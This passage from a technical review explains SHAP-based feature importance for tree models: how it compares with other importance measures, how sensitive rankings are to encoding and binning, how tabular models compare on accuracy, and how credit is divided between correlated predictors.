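| Mean absolute | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Mean squared | 0.136 | 0.160 |

Only patient 5 has kidney disease. Blood pressure ranks first by mean absolute SHAP because it shifts everyone's prediction moderately. Squaring gives more weight to the one large shift from kidney disease, which therefore ranks first by mean squared SHAP. The rare mutation from the first section moves up for the same reason, with a mean squared SHAP of 0.04, compared with 0.01 for the predictor that shifts every prediction slightly.

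If a model adds up one function per predictor, and the background data are the same cases that are averaged over, the mean square of a predictor's interventional SHAP values is the variance of its function.

### What the average hides, and two plots that show it

A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values drops the sign, so it does not show whether high blood pressure raises or lowers the predicted risk. It also hides differences between groups. Suppose smoking has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5 among patients under 50 and 0.1 among older ones, while blood pressure has 0.25 in both groups. If a quarter of the patients are under 50, smoking averages 0.2 overall and ranks below blood pressure, although its value is twice that of blood pressure among the younger patients.

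A beeswarm plot shows each individual SHAP value. Each predictor has its own row, in which each case is a dot placed horizontally by its SHAP value. Dots with similar SHAP values pile up, so the row is thicker where there are more cases. A dot's colour shows whether the case has a high or low value of the predictor. If the high values lie on the right, higher values of the predictor go with higher predictions. If high and low values are mixed on both sides, the direction of this relationship probably depends on something else.

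Lundberg and colleagues drew such a plot for a model of mortality based on 14,407 people and 79 predictors. Men's dots lie to the right of women's, meaning higher predicted mortality. Many medical tests have a dense cluster of dots and a long tail to the right, because an extreme result greatly raises the predicted risk of death for a few people. None of the rare, large effects lowers the predicted risk.

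A dependence plot shows one predictor in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical. In Lundberg and colleagues' model of kidney disease, the plot for systolic pressure turns upward at about 125 mmHg. Vertical spread among dots at the same predictor value shows interactions. Many people in the mortality data have a recorded pressure of 180, but their SHAP values for it differ because the model adds more risk for high pressure in younger people than in older people. In a model made only of one-split trees, everyone with the same pressure would get the same SHAP value for it.

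### Scale, cases and weights

An analyst can change the ranking without changing the model, for example by explaining probabilities instead of log-odds. Suppose smoking mainly affects predictions for low-risk people, moving them from log-odds of −5 to −3, while blood oxygen mainly affects people with roughly even odds, moving them from −0.5 to 0.5. Smoking's shift is twice as large in log-odds. In probabilities, however, smoking raises the risk by only 4 percentage points, from 0.7 to 4.7 percent, while oxygen raises it by 24 points, from 38 to 62 percent. The better scale depends on the purpose. Probabilities suit a decision that depends on absolute risk, while log-odds also reflect large relative changes in small risks.

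The choice of cases matters because mean absolute SHAP is an average over them. A ranking for everyone in a hospital database can differ from a ranking for the patients in intensive care, even with the same model. Surveys raise a similar problem when they deliberately include too many people from some groups. Each respondent then has a weight $w_i$, the number of people in the population whom that respondent represents, and the average for the population is

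$$I_j^{w} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,|\phi_{ij}|}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the smoking example, suppose people under 50 are a quarter of the sample but half of the population. Weighting the sample to match the population raises smoking's average from 0.2 to 0.3, which moves smoking ahead of blood pressure. For interventional SHAP values, the background data should also represent the population, so it should be weighted too.

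The sampling weight itself should not be a predictor. UCI Adult, a US census extract that researchers often use to test methods, includes a column of these weights. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, removed the column before fitting a model because it records how many people a row represents, not an attribute of the person.

### Several columns for one variable

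Researchers often turn a categorical variable such as region into one column per category, each holding 1 or 0. This is called one-hot encoding, and it gives the variable several SHAP values per case. To rank region as a whole, an analyst must add these values within each case and only then take the absolute value:

$$I_{\text{region}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl|\sum_{c}\phi_{ic}\Bigr|$$

where $c$ runs over the region columns. Suppose a person's SHAP values are +0.3 for "north" and −0.3 for "south". Together they change the prediction by 0. Taking absolute values first would give 0.6, which is as much as a strong predictor might get, for a variable that contributed nothing to this prediction.

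Listing the columns separately can cause the opposite error. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a smoking variable with a "yes" column and a "no" column. A non-smoker may get a lower predicted cancer risk both because "no" is 1 and because "yes" is 0. If each column contributes −0.2, smoking contributes −0.4 in total, but the ranking lists it as two weaker predictors.

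### Bins and merged categories

Taking the logarithm of income hardly affects a boosted model, because the splits depend only on the order of the values. Grouping income or age into a few bins does affect it, because the differences within each bin are lost.

Hwang and colleagues tested this with XGBoost models that predict from eight predictors whether a person earns more than $50,000, using data on 46,144 people in Virginia. They replaced exact age with bins, retrained the model, and compared each person's predictor ranking with the one from the original model. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places. Where age had been the most important predictor, it often fell by three to five places. On average, age became more important as the bins got finer.

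Hwang and colleagues also changed the coding while keeping the trained model fixed. For one person, grouping age into 12 intervals moved age from first place to fifth in the ranking. A company could exploit this to hide its use of age or race. When they searched for age bins that pushed age down the ranking, at least 88 percent of the explanations still pointed to the original predicted class. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

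With eight predictors, age can move 20 places only if the ranking counts one-hot columns separately. Many of those columns have small SHAP values, so a modest change in age's SHAP value can move it past a lot of them. The figure of 20 also describes extreme cases among individual rankings, so it does not show that the average ranking for the whole population would change as much.

Patel followed up on this work with a random forest, keeping each categorical variable as a single predictor. That left 12 predictors to rank instead of the 106 columns that one-hot encoding would have produced, 15 of them for occupation. Patel trained the forest once, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of 3, 5 or 10 bins, and explained 120 predictions before and after binning. Patel computed the SHAP values with Kernel SHAP, whose results vary between runs, and used that variation as a benchmark.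 Binning changed the SHAP value of age by 2.4 to 59 times as much as a rerun did. But the rankings barely changed. The median Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after binning, where 1 means the same order, was at least 0.979 for every set of bins, and the top three predictors were typically the same.

Patel also proved that binning age before it enters a model with fixed parameters gives exactly the same Kernel SHAP values as explaining the original model with ages binned for both the people being explained and the background data. Binning changed the predicted class for at most 5.8 percent of people, so accuracy checks would not have revealed the change in age's SHAP values.

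The two studies differ in their models, their coding and the changes they report, so they do not show how much binning usually matters. In Patel's data, binning age affected its own rank more than the rest of the list. With three equal-width bins, age changed rank for 80 percent of people, usually by one or two places.

### Credit for the prediction and credit for accuracy

Because mean absolute SHAP ignores the true outcomes, it cannot tell whether a predictor makes the predictions better. Other importance measures do use the outcomes:

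| Measure | What earns a predictor credit | Outcomes used | Can be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | Moving the predictions | None | No |
| Split gain | Reducing error when the trees split on it | Training cases | No |
| Permutation importance | Errors that grow when its column is shuffled | Usually held-out cases | Yes |
| SAGE | Reducing expected error, averaged over all orders of joining | Usually held-out cases | Yes |

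Split gain adds up the reduction in error from every split on a predictor. In the first section's income model, the split on schooling reduced the squared error by 900 and the split on age reduced it by 400. The SHAP values have a magnitude of 7.5 for schooling and 5 for age. Schooling is therefore 2.25 times as important as age by split gain or mean squared SHAP, but only 1.5 times as important by mean absolute SHAP. Two papers that report importance as percentages of the total can show different gaps between the same predictors just because one uses a measure based on squared effects and the other doesn't.

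A more serious problem is that split gain is measured on the training cases. Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Local MDI+* that this rewards overfitting, in which the trees fit chance patterns in those cases. Predictors with many different values benefit most, because they offer more possible splits and so more chances to find such a pattern.

Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, show how large this bias can be. In their example, the outcome is the sum of a continuous predictor, a binary predictor and random noise, all independent and with equal variance. In a fully grown tree with plenty of data, the continuous predictor gets two thirds of the importance and the binary one a third. A path through the tree can split on the binary predictor only once, so all later splits use the continuous one, including those that fit the noise. Adding a tiny random number to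 each value of the binary predictor makes the shares equal.

In a simulation with 25 continuous and 25 binary predictors, this trick greatly improved the rankings from random forests. In one setting, the chance that a relevant predictor ranked above an irrelevant one rose from 80 to 94 percent. The trick had little effect on XGBoost's rankings, so the bias may matter less for boosted models with shallow trees than for forests of deep ones.

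Permutation importance, which the first section used for the bicycle data, changes one column at a time. It works badly when predictors are highly correlated, as Liang and colleagues note, because shuffling breaks the connection between them. SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, instead applies Shapley's rule to accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the payoff of a set $S$ of known predictors as

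$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ is a measure of error such as squared error, $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction, and $f_S$ is the model's expected prediction when only the predictors in $S$ are known. The payoff is how much knowing $S$ reduces the error, and the SAGE values of all predictors add up to the total reduction. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that SAGE uses the fitted model instead of training a new one for each subset.

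Computing SHAP values for each case's error and averaging them across cases also gives SAGE values. Lundberg and colleagues used the values for individual cases to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the later data. The problem was not visible in the model's overall error, but the SHAP values of the error for one of the rooms changed sharply at the swap.

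*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that when predictors are correlated, SAGE can credit one that the model never uses if it averages unknown predictors over their distribution given the known ones. In practice, Covert and colleagues' algorithm ignores these correlations, which brings the values closer to what the model uses.

SAGE is not always much better than simpler measures either. Covert and colleagues took many subsets of predictors, added up the importance scores within each, and correlated the totals with the accuracy of models retrained on those subsets. On a bicycle rental dataset, the correlation was 0.982 for SAGE and 0.980 for permutation importance. On a credit dataset, permutation importance had a slightly higher correlation than SAGE.

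### Why noise can earn SHAP importance

Suppose a model predicts income in thousands, and one predictor records whether a person was born on an even or an odd day of the month. This predictor has nothing to do with income, but by chance, people born on even days in the training data earn 4 more than those born on odd days, after accounting for the other predictors. The model therefore learns to add 2 for an even day and subtract 2 for an odd one.

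The predictor's mean absolute SHAP value is 2. On the training cases, the predictor reduces the mean squared error by 4, so it looks useful. On new cases, the true difference is zero, so the adjustment of 2 in either direction raises the mean squared error by 4, and the predictor's SAGE value is −4. Its mean absolute SHAP value is still 2, because the model makes the same adjustments for new people as for the old ones. Computing SAGE or permutation importance on held-out cases therefore shows that the predictor fitted noise, but computing an ordinary SHAP ranking on them does not.

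Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo published an early test of this problem. Dunn and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, generated data with six predictors, of which three affected the outcome and three did not. They fitted XGBoost, repeated the experiment 2,000 times, and reported each predictor's share of the total importance. With 5,000 cases, the shares were:

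| | Binary predictor with the largest effect | Two weaker predictors | Three unrelated predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, less noise in the outcome | 0.53 | 0.14 and 0.14 | about 0.07 each |
| SHAP, more noise in the outcome | 0.42 | 0.15 and 0.11 | about 0.11 each |
| XGBoost's own score, less noise | 0.92 | 0.02 and 0.03 | about 0.01 each |

With less noise in the outcome, the three unrelated predictors together got a fifth of the SHAP importance. With more noise they got almost a third, and one of the weaker real predictors was barely ahead of them.

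Dunn and colleagues give the correct shares as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but they measure shares of the reduction in squared error. Mean absolute SHAP for the true function would give roughly two thirds to the strongest predictor and a sixth to each of the others. Part of the gap between 0.53 and 0.8 therefore comes from comparing two different measures. That difference does not explain the importance given to the unrelated predictors, which should be zero by either measure. Dunn and colleagues worked for Interpretable AI, which sells software for Optimal Trees, the method that did best in their tests. They also tuned only the depth of the XGBoost trees, although they report that tuning other settings made no difference.

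Later studies support this. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) traced a bias in SHAP values for random forests to the use of the training cases. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested corrections for this bias in a simulation with 2,000 cases and 50 predictors. Only five predictors, which had relatively few categories, were informative. Ordinary SHAP importance ranked an informative predictor above an uninformative one 82 percent of the time. A correction based on cases left out when each tree was trained raised this to 85 percent, while another, which shrinks SHAP values that disagree with values from separate data, lowered it to 79 percent. These figures are averages over only five repetitions, so the differences between methods are uncertain, but ordinary SHAP importance clearly made errors, with almost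 one pair in five in the wrong order.

*RoSHAP* (2026) found in a simulation with XGBoost that a single SHAP ranking can also miss predictors that matter. A small non-zero bar is weak evidence that a predictor carries any information. *LLpowershap* (2024) proposes a stricter comparison than zero. It adds five columns of random numbers to the data, computes SHAP values of the error on held-out cases, and compares each real predictor with the strongest random one.

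### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Changing the scale, the coding or the importance measure produces a second ranking, and "similar" can mean several things. Take three rankings of the same five predictors:

| Place | Ranking A | Ranking B | Ranking C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | age | pressure | age |
| 2 | pressure | age | glucose |
| 3 | glucose | smoking | pressure |
| 4 | smoking | glucose | income |
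| 5 | income | income | smoking |

Spearman correlation uses the difference $d_j$ between each predictor's places in the two rankings. With $M$ predictors and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Between A and B, four predictors move by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six explanation methods in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

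Top-$k$ Jaccard overlap compares only the sets of the first $k$ predictors. It divides the number of predictors that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one. The top three of A and B share age and pressure and contain four different predictors, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Some papers report the share of the top $k$ in common, which here is 2/3, so a paper needs to state which formula it uses. Neither figure depends on the order within the top three.

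Rank-biased overlap takes account of the order and gives the top places more weight. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of predictors that the two rankings have in common in their first $\ell$ places. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{M} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^M, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{1}{M}$$

For A and B, the shares are 0, 1, 2/3, 1 and 1. With $p = 0.8$, the result is 0.76.

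Ranking C shows why the choice of measure matters. Its Spearman correlation with A is also 0.8, because four predictors again move by one place. But C has the same three predictors at the top as A, so the Jaccard overlap is 1. The same predictor also ranks first, which raises the rank-biased overlap to 0.89. For a paper that discusses only its leading predictors, B is a much bigger change from A than C is.

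Two random rankings of 20 predictors share on average five of their top ten, a Jaccard overlap of one third, so Hwang and colleagues compare their results with those from randomised rankings. They also found that the distance between two sets of SHAP values can be small even when the leading predictors change. Patel found large changes in the SHAP values of age with almost no change in the order of the predictors. Researchers who interpret both the size of the SHAP values and the ranking therefore need to check the stability of both.

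## What the combination does well, compared with linear and other readable models

A SHAP ranking describes a fitted model, so it matters little if the model predicts badly. People usually fit boosted trees instead of a regression because the trees predict better. That is still mostly true when the alternative is a linear model, but boosted trees are no longer the most accurate method for tabular data.

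### Accuracy in 2026

In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues wrote that tree-based models consistently outperform standard neural networks on tabular data. In their three medical datasets, boosted trees beat both a neural network and a linear model. In June 2025, *TabArena*, which launched a continuously updated benchmark of the same name, found that the best neural networks matched or beat boosted trees, as did foundation models on small datasets.

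A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is a neural network trained once, usually on synthetic tables. It then takes the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the outcomes of the other rows without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the TabArena standings at the end of October 2026, when 99 entries competed on 51 datasets. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000.

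| Method | All datasets | Classification (38) | Regression (13) | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 | 8% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,476 | 1,464 | 1,670 | 15% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 | 17% |
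| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 | 18% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 21% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 34% |

The foundation models ran with default settings. For every other method, the table shows the best version, which combines several tuned models. By these ratings, LightGBM should beat a linear model on about 92 percent of datasets and lose to Kumo-Tabular on about 96 percent.

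Elo counts wins but doesn't measure their size, so the last column shows how much lower the best method's error is, on average across all datasets. For a binary outcome, the error is 1 minus the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a random case with the event a higher risk than a random case without it. If the best method reached an AUC of 0.90 on some dataset, the average gaps for classification would put LightGBM at about 0.876, an explainable boosting machine at 0.872 and logistic regression at 0.853. The differences are larger for regression. Where the best method's typical error is 10, LightGBM's would be about 11.2 and a linear model's about 16.3.

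Tuning matters a lot. With default settings, XGBoost is rated 1,209 and LightGBM 1,184, both below a tuned explainable boosting machine. A researcher who fits XGBoost with its defaults may therefore have given up a readable model without gaining accuracy.

By 16 November the leaderboard had 109 entries, and foundation models still led the tuned tree ensembles, according to the Neuralk-AI Research Team (2026) in *Seldon TFM family*, which presents the team's own foundation models. The foundation models' lead is less secure on very large tables and on tasks where the test cases come from new groups, such as a hospital that was not in the training data. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets that includes both. After accounting for other properties of the datasets, the best foundation model ranked about 8 places lower, out of 28 entries, on datasets with more than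 100,000 rows and about 6 places lower on grouped data. Several of the paper's researchers also develop foundation models, so they had little reason to exaggerate this weakness. But RealMLP, not boosted trees, had the best average rank on both kinds of data. Newer foundation models have since taken the lead on BeyondArena as a whole. In October, Kumo-Tabular had a classification rating of 1,405 there, compared with 1,169 for CatBoost.

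Boosted trees still have a clear advantage for anyone who wants SHAP values, because TreeSHAP works only on trees and explains a case in a fraction of a second. Kernel SHAP needs 200,000 predictions to explain one case with 2,000 subsets of predictors and 100 background cases. In the Neuralk team's figures, the median time for 1,000 predictions ranges from under 0.1 to over 8 seconds among TabArena's ten best entries. At those rates, one Kernel SHAP explanation would take from under 20 seconds to almost half an hour.

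### When logistic regression does as well

Benchmark averages say little about any one clinical question. La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, trained models on the health records of 899 patients and tested them on 300 others. The task was to recognise three conditions that doctors had identified by reading the charts:

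| AUC in the test patients | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hypertension with unexplained low potassium | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Treatment-resistant hypertension | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The logistic regression used a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. With another common penalty, it reached 0.91 for treatment-resistant hypertension, still below the random forest. La Cava and colleagues did not test boosted trees, but a random forest can also fit curves and interactions, and this flexibility barely improved performance for two of the three conditions.

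Flexibility can even make predictions worse. Lundberg and colleagues simulated a binary outcome that depended on age and body mass index, and gradually made the effect of body mass index more curved. Logistic regression predicted better than boosted trees until the effect was curved enough. A boosted model has to estimate the shape of every relationship from the data, which is unnecessary if the relationships are straight lines.

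### Curves and thresholds

When a relationship is not linear, a linear model can mislead even if its accuracy looks acceptable. Suppose the log-odds of stroke do not change with systolic pressure up to 125 mmHg, then rise by 0.03 per mmHg. A linear model might fit a single slope of 0.015. It would then predict a difference in log-odds of 0.15 both between 105 and 115 mmHg and between 155 and 165 mmHg, when the true differences are 0 and 0.3. A SHAP dependence plot for a boosted model would show the bend, as it did for kidney disease.

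Failing to fit a curved effect can also distort the rest of a linear model. In the simulation above, only age and body mass index affected the outcome. As the effect of body mass index became more curved, the logistic regression put increasing weight on irrelevant predictors. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that boosted trees can be preferable even when a linear model is equally accurate, because the trees use the predictors in a way that is closer to how the data arose.

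A regression with only straight lines misses curves, but a statistician who suspected a curve could add a squared term or a spline, which is a flexible smooth curve. Boosted trees can fit the curve without anyone suspecting it beforehand. However, trees predict in steps, so a dependence plot can show small jumps that come from the choice of split points. A bend that many cases support is better evidence of a threshold than a single sharp jump.

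### Interaction values

A dependence plot can show that an interaction exists, through the vertical spread of its dots, but not which other predictor causes it. SHAP interaction values answer that question by splitting each prediction among pairs of predictors as well as single ones. For two different predictors $i$ and $j$,

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{S} \frac{s!\,(M-2-s)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

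Here $S$ runs over all sets of predictors that contain neither $i$ nor $j$, and $s$ is the number of predictors in $S$. The bracket is what the two predictors add together beyond the sum of what each adds alone, when the predictors in $S$ are already known. The factor of one half in front gives half of the interaction to $\Phi_{ij}$ and half to $\Phi_{ji}$. What remains of a predictor's SHAP value is its main effect:

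$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\Phi_{ij}$$

For the stroke patient in the first section, the model's output was −3.0 with neither fact known, −2.4 with the blood pressure, −2.0 with the age and −1.0 with both. The bracket is therefore −1.0 + 2.4 + 2.0 − 3.0 = 0.4, and each half is 0.2. The SHAP values of 0.8 and 1.2 become:

| | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.6 | 0.2 |
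| Age | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Each row adds up to that predictor's SHAP value, so the whole table still adds up to 2.0.

Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model predicts a higher risk for men than for women, and the interaction values between age and sex showed that this gap was widest at about age 60. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that heart disease, which kills more men than women around that age, could explain it. In their kidney model, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove, was also high. A regression can include both interactions, but only if somebody thinks to add them, and the 79 predictors in the mortality data form 3,081 possible pairs.

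Trees also make the calculation feasible. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that methods that work for any model would need over three years of processor time to compute the interaction values for their kidney data.

Whether two predictors interact can depend on the scale. Suppose the log-odds start at −3, and high blood pressure and old age each add 1 without interacting. Each alone then raises the risk from 4.7 to 11.9 percent, and both together raise it to 26.9 percent. That is 7.8 percentage points more than adding the two separate increases would give, so the same model has an interaction when its predictions are explained as probabilities.

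### Finding errors in the data

SHAP values can describe relationships and also help check a dataset for common problems such as leakage, where the training data contain information that would not be available when the model makes real predictions. For example, a model might predict hospital deaths from records that include transfers to palliative care. The transfer would probably come first in the SHAP ranking, and a doctor would see at once that staff record it only after they expect the patient to die.

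Coding errors can be just as visible. *Beyond IID* notes that many public datasets mark missing values with numbers such as 999 or −1. In a dependence plot for age, people with an "age" of 999 would form a separate cluster far to the right. (A simple histogram would show them too, and costs less.)

Other errors are harder to find without attributions. While monitoring their model of how long hospital procedures take, Lundberg and colleagues found a real error in addition to the room labels they had swapped on purpose. The part of the model's error that came from general anaesthesia jumped shortly after the training period, which led them to a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed. A second predictor, atrial fibrillation, at first reduced the error but gradually began to increase it, because new technology and staff had changed how long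 procedures for that condition took.

These checks work only when the problem is in a particular column. *Beyond IID* includes a dataset on musk molecules, with several rows for the same molecule. When the rows are split at random, almost every model has an error of about zero, because each test molecule also appears in the training data. A SHAP ranking may still look reasonable, because the fault is in the split.

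### A study of falls in 220,341 patients

Researchers can also use SHAP values to improve a simpler model. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) tried this in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data*, using linked health records from Lothian, Scotland. The study included 220,341 patients aged 50 or older who had registered with a general practice between January 2015 and February 2020. Within a year, 8,489 of them (3.85 percent) had a fall or a related injury.

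Yan and Tsaftaris first fitted a random survival forest, a random forest for data on the time until an event. They then turned its SHAP values into suggestions for a Cox model, the standard regression for such data, in which each predictor multiplies the rate of events by a constant factor. The forest is an ensemble of trees, like a gradient-boosted model, but it is not boosted. They trained on 80 percent of the data and tested on the rest.

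The method suggested excluding 15 of the 59 candidate predictors (eight classes of medication and seven other illnesses). It also suggested curves for age, frailty, body mass index and the deprivation of the patient's area, and interactions of age with stroke, osteoporosis, loop diuretics and frailty. When Yan and Tsaftaris repeated the analysis with all 409 available variables, the method suggested 304 exclusions, four curves and two interactions.

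| | 59 variables, ordinary Cox model | 59 variables, with suggestions | 409 variables, ordinary Cox model | 409 variables, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| Parameters | 73 | 70 | 423 | 129 |
| Calibration slope | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.846 | 0.952 |

Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who fell earlier had the higher predicted risk. With 59 variables, it rose by 0.004 (95 percent confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007). The gain is probably real, but the new model correctly orders only four more pairs per thousand and would change few decisions about individual patients. Either the ordinary Cox model already captured most of the information these variables contain about falls, or the suggestions left out some of the patterns the forest had learned.

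The result for 409 variables is more impressive, mainly because the suggestions reduced overfitting and less because of the rise of 0.009. The ordinary model did slightly worse with 409 variables than with 59, and its calibration slope of 0.846 means that its predictions were too extreme, both signs of overfitting. The suggestions removed more than two thirds of the parameters and brought the slope close to the ideal value of 1. A penalised regression can also reduce overfitting, so this does not prove that SHAP values are necessary. Yan and Tsaftaris report that their method also worked on three public datasets, but they tested the falls model only on patients from the same region. Another forest might have suggested different exclusions, and a variable that the forest did not need could still affect the risk of falling.

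### Coefficients and explainable boosting machines

A regression coefficient says how much the prediction changes when one predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. This holds for every case, and standard software gives a confidence interval with it. For a linear model, interventional SHAP values add nothing to what the coefficients already say:

$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_j\,(x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)$$

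where $\bar{x}_j$ is the predictor's average in the background data. With a coefficient of 0.02 per mmHg and an average pressure of 130, everyone with a pressure of 150 has a SHAP value of 0.4. In a boosted model, no such formula exists.

An explainable boosting machine lies between the two. It predicts with a sum of curves, plus a limited number of interactions between pairs:

$$F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

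The program builds each curve by boosting small trees that each split on only one predictor. Each $f_j$ can be drawn as a line and each $f_{jk}$ as a coloured grid, and together these plots show the whole model. If the model has no pair terms, a predictor's interventional SHAP values are its curve, shifted so that the average is zero.

With a boosted model, SHAP plots are a summary. They can show what the model did for the cases in the data, but a reader could not reproduce its prediction for a new patient from them. An explainable boosting machine allows that, because it leaves out interactions among three or more predictors. (With hundreds of predictors, though, few people would look at every curve.)

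The ratings of Cheng and colleagues give an idea of how much accuracy is lost for this readability. For classification, LightGBM leads the explainable boosting machine by 114 points, so it should win about two comparisons in three. The average gap to the best method is 19 percent for LightGBM and 22 percent for the explainable boosting machine. For regression, the lead grows to 365 points, or almost nine wins in ten, with gaps of 11 and 16 percent. The regression comparison uses only 13 datasets, however, and the explainable boosting machine's rating in it is very uncertain. For a yes-or-no outcome, which is common in medicine, the loss of accuracy is usually small, whereas a plain linear model is often much less accurate.

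### Should the model be readable in the first place?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using readable models, rather than explaining black boxes, when decisions have serious consequences. She denies that accuracy generally requires an unreadable model, at least for data with meaningful predictors. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A few rules based on age, sex and the number of previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately. She also argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box, because it would then be the same as the model and could replace it.

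La Cava and colleagues make a similar case for medicine, where a doctor should be able to question a prediction. They used FEAT, a program that searches for short formulas. Its model for treatment-resistant hypertension has only six terms, one of which is whether the patient's highest calcium level exceeded 10.1 mg/dL. This looked odd, so they investigated. High calcium was associated with more days on thiazide diuretics, a type of blood pressure drug, so calcium was probably a proxy for treatment. A SHAP plot could have prompted the same investigation, but an odd predictor is much easier to overlook among 331 predictors.

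The main reply to Rudin is that her first claim holds for some datasets but not others. For treatment-resistant hypertension, the short formula reached an AUC of 0.93 and the random forest 0.96. La Cava and colleagues accept that a readable model may be less accurate, but consider it preferable if the loss is modest and the model is safer or easier to use. They do not think every model has to be readable. Linear models are not always readable either. One of the study's logistic regressions, for example, had 331 terms.

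Rudin's criticism about faithfulness fits best where a second, simpler model imitates the first and sometimes predicts something else. It fits TreeSHAP less well, because SHAP values come from the trees themselves and add up to the actual prediction. They are still an incomplete explanation, since very different models can give a patient the same SHAP values, and the values do not show what the model would predict if the patient's blood pressure were lower.

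The strength of her argument also depends on what the model is for. A judge or doctor who acts on a prediction needs to know how the model reached it. A researcher looking for unexpected curved relationships can use a boosted model to find them and then test them in a regression. Yan and Tsaftaris did much the same with their forest, and they recommend a Cox model with 70 parameters for predicting falls.

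## How credit is divided between correlated predictors

When two predictors carry nearly the same information, a model may use both or only one. If it uses only one, SHAP can give that predictor all the credit or share the credit with the unused one, depending on the value function. Both results can be correct for the same fitted model.

### Marginal and conditional value functions

Let $f$ be a fitted model, $x$ the case to explain, $S$ the set of known predictors and $\bar{S}$ the rest. $X$ stands for a random case from the population. The marginal value function is

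$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr]$$

and the conditional value function is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Suppose a model predicts diabetes from weight and waist circumference, and we know only that a patient weighs 110 kg. The marginal function pairs 110 kg with each waist measurement in the population and averages the predictions. The conditional function uses only the waist measurements of people who weigh 110 kg. If weight and waist circumference were independent, the two averages would be the same.

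Interventional TreeSHAP estimates the marginal version, but researchers who want the conditional one need software other than TreeSHAP. (A third option, which *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) develops, also needs to know which predictors affect which.)

### Two correlated predictors in a linear model

A linear model with two predictors is simple enough to work out by hand. Let $f = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, where both predictors have a standard normal distribution and their correlation is $r$. If only $x_1$ is known, the best guess for the other predictor is $r x_1$. The value functions are then:

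| Known | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0$ | $0$ |
| $x_1$ only | $b_1x_1$ | $b_1x_1 + b_2 r x_1$ |
| $x_2$ only | $b_2x_2$ | $b_2x_2 + b_1 r x_2$ |
| Both | $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ | $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ |

In the marginal column, learning $x_1$ always adds $b_1x_1$, so that is its SHAP value. In the conditional column, $x_1$ adds $b_1x_1 + b_2 r x_1$ if it comes first and $b_1x_1 - b_1 r x_2$ if it comes second. The average of the two is

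$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}} = b_1x_1 + \frac{r}{2}\,(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2)$$

and swapping the indices gives the value for $x_2$.

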